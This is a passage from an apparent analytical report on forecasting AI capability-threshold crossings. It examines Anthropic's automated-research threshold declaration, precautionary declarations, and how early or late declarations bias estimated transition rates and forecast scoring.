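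A precautionary declaration may never be confirmed or refuted. Once the safeguards are running, the developer has less reason to spend money on proving that an old model needed them, and new models soon make the question less interesting. OpenAI still describes its High rating in biology as precautionary more than a year after assigning it. At least three of the six declarations listed at the start of this report were precautionary, so at least half of this tiny dataset may have the wrong dates or record crossings that had not happened.

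### A pace just below double

Anthropic's automated-research threshold was harder to judge than Astra's level because the company was measuring its own rate of progress and its estimate was almost exactly at the threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

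Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it admitted that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

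METR has a point. Suppose the true figure is normally distributed around 1.97, with an invented standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that it is at least 2 would then be 46 percent. An estimate this close to the threshold is very weak evidence of which side the company is on.

Most of the researchers concerned still leaned against a crossing by 15 July, which is compatible with METR's view that one was plausible. The pace isn't the only condition. Automation must also be a cause, and Zinner points out that the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

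For example, someone might give the doubling a 40 percent chance, allowing for Anthropic's suspicion that the estimate was too high, and give each of the other two conditions an 80 percent chance. If the three were independent, the chance of a crossing would be about 26 percent. That person could call the crossing plausible and still think it probably hadn't happened. The numbers are invented and the conditions probably aren't independent, but the example shows why measuring the pace more precisely would not have settled the question.

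### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's public position then changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Share prospectus | It might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had recognised an acceleration late before |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
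| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, because of expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

Zinner, who compared the three versions of the prospectus, also noticed the last one no longer includes a sentence saying Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced the decision separately in its newsroom or on its policy page.

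Outsiders had already begun to disagree with Anthropic. Cotra concluded on 6 November that the company had already crossed the threshold, based on METR's assessment of its pace and the wording of the policy. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's system card decision on biological weapons but objected strongly to its decision on automated research, which came only days after METR's assessment.

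Part of this dispute comes from asking about one model when the threshold covers a whole company. Mythos 5.2 apparently isn't close to replacing Anthropic's research staff, but a test of one model can't show whether the company's pace has doubled. Zinner is right that the system card and the prospectus can both be correct. Some of the card's evidence was also fairly old, since METR made its observations about the model on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic published them.

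The policy lets Anthropic declare the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubled pace. Allowing for expectation makes sense because benchmark results show progress only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for a clear trend might strengthen its safeguards too late.

It is also much harder to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts of a future model's results, as Mowshowitz notes, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing them. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain.

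This affects how the hidden state should be defined. If the state is "the pace has doubled", Anthropic's declaration is an error-prone test that can come out positive before the crossing. The company's own expectation is enough if the state is instead "Anthropic has met its threshold". The threshold would then have been met on 10 November even if later models disappointed and the pace never doubled.

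The second definition is the relevant one for planning around Anthropic's safeguards, since the same measures apply under the policy whether a doubling is expected or observed. The first is better for forecasting what AI can do. A forecaster who needs both could use three states: no doubling expected, doubling expected, and doubling observed. The model would have to allow a return from the second state to the first, because an expectation can turn out to be wrong. The pace can also fall, unlike the ability of a developer's best model so far.

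### How early and late declarations change the rates

A forecaster who estimates rates from declarations measures the time between announcements, which may differ from the time between crossings. Declaring Critical early or High late makes the stay at High look too short, so the estimated rate of moving from High to Critical is too high. Declaring Critical late or High early has the opposite effect.

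The next table uses the same invented example, with a true rate of 0.5 a year from High to Critical, but with the declarations shifted by an average of six months.

| Declaration of High | Declaration of Critical | Average time between them | Estimated rate | Chance of Critical within a year of High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | On time | 2 years | 0.50 a year | 39% |
| On time | Six months early | 1.5 years | 0.67 a year | 49% |
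| On time | Six months late | 2.5 years | 0.40 a year | 33% |
| Six months early | On time | 2.5 years | 0.40 a year | 33% |
| Six months early | Six months late | 3 years | 0.33 a year | 28% |

If both declarations were six months early, the errors would cancel and the estimated time spent at High would still be correct. But the average wait to reach High would appear to be nine months instead of fifteen, which would raise the estimated rate of reaching High from 0.8 to 1.33 a year.

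OpenAI's record in cybersecurity probably resembles the last row, though with smaller errors. OpenAI may have declared High before any model reached that threshold, and Critical some time after Astra did. If the first declaration was two months early and the second was one month late, the true stay in High was about 117 days rather than 208, and the estimated rate rises from 1.76 to 3.1 a year. Both corrections are guesses, and they are small next to the uncertainty from having only one crossing. A longer record would reduce that uncertainty, but if companies kept declaring High early and Critical late, the estimated rate would still be too low.

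Treating models as High in biology as a precaution has the same effect on the pooled estimate of about 0.5 crossings a year, which came from one crossing in 709 days. If OpenAI's models actually reached High in biology only halfway through the 501 days, the rate rises to 0.8 a year, and the chance of reaching Critical within a year of High rises from 40 to 55 percent.

Late declarations also distort estimates of a developer's current level and the forecasts based on them. Suppose that developers move from High to Critical at a rate of 0.5 a year and always declare Critical four months after crossing. A developer that has been at High for at least four months and has announced nothing would have a 15 percent chance of being at Critical already. The chance that it will be at Critical within the thirty weeks it needs to build safeguards would be 36 percent, but a forecaster who assumed it had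 not yet crossed would give 25 percent.

Some of the delay arises because companies use models internally before releasing them. Brinsa reports that METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most of Anthropic's employees. A forecaster who has those dates should prefer them to release dates, but outsiders usually don't have them.

### Scoring against a company's forecast

Forecasts about capability levels usually resolve on declarations that a level has been reached, because those are public and have dates. This is reasonable when a declaration follows from test results. When a company instead declares a threshold met because it expects that to be true, forecasters are partly predicting the company's expectations.

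Two hypothetical forecasters estimate the chance that Anthropic's pace will double by the end of 2026. One expects AI research to speed up slowly and says 20 percent, while the other says 80 percent. Both give the same probability that the company will declare the threshold met. In this example, the company makes that declaration based on what it expects to happen, and the pace doesn't double until 2027.

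| Question for 2026 | Outcome | Brier score of the 20% forecast | Brier score of the 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic declare the threshold met? | Yes | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Will the pace double? | No | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Lower scores are better, so the choice of question reverses the ranking. The first forecaster was right about the technology but wrong about the company. Anyone who used the declaration scores to pick an expert for a panel on AI progress would choose the wrong person.

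Forecasts should not be scored against the probability that a crossing happened, in place of declarations, because that probability depends on each forecaster's own prior. After one positive result in the earlier example, it is 55 percent for a forecaster who started at 13.1 percent and 84 percent for one who started at 39.3 percent.

With a hidden Markov model, forecasters can do better by forecasting something observable as well as the hidden crossing. A developer that starts below High has a 13.1 percent chance of being at Critical after a year, but a 19.2 percent chance of a positive test then. Forecasters can score the second number as soon as the test result is public, even if the result is wrong. Poor scores over many forecasts could mean that the transition rates or the assumed error rates are wrong, so forecasters should write down both in advance.

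A question about declarations should specify whether a precaution or an expectation counts as one. For Anthropic, a forecaster could record "declared by expectation" on 10 November and leave the question about the pace open. Zinner notes that Anthropic has promised further reports on the threshold and on its overall acceleration, which may provide the evidence to resolve that question.
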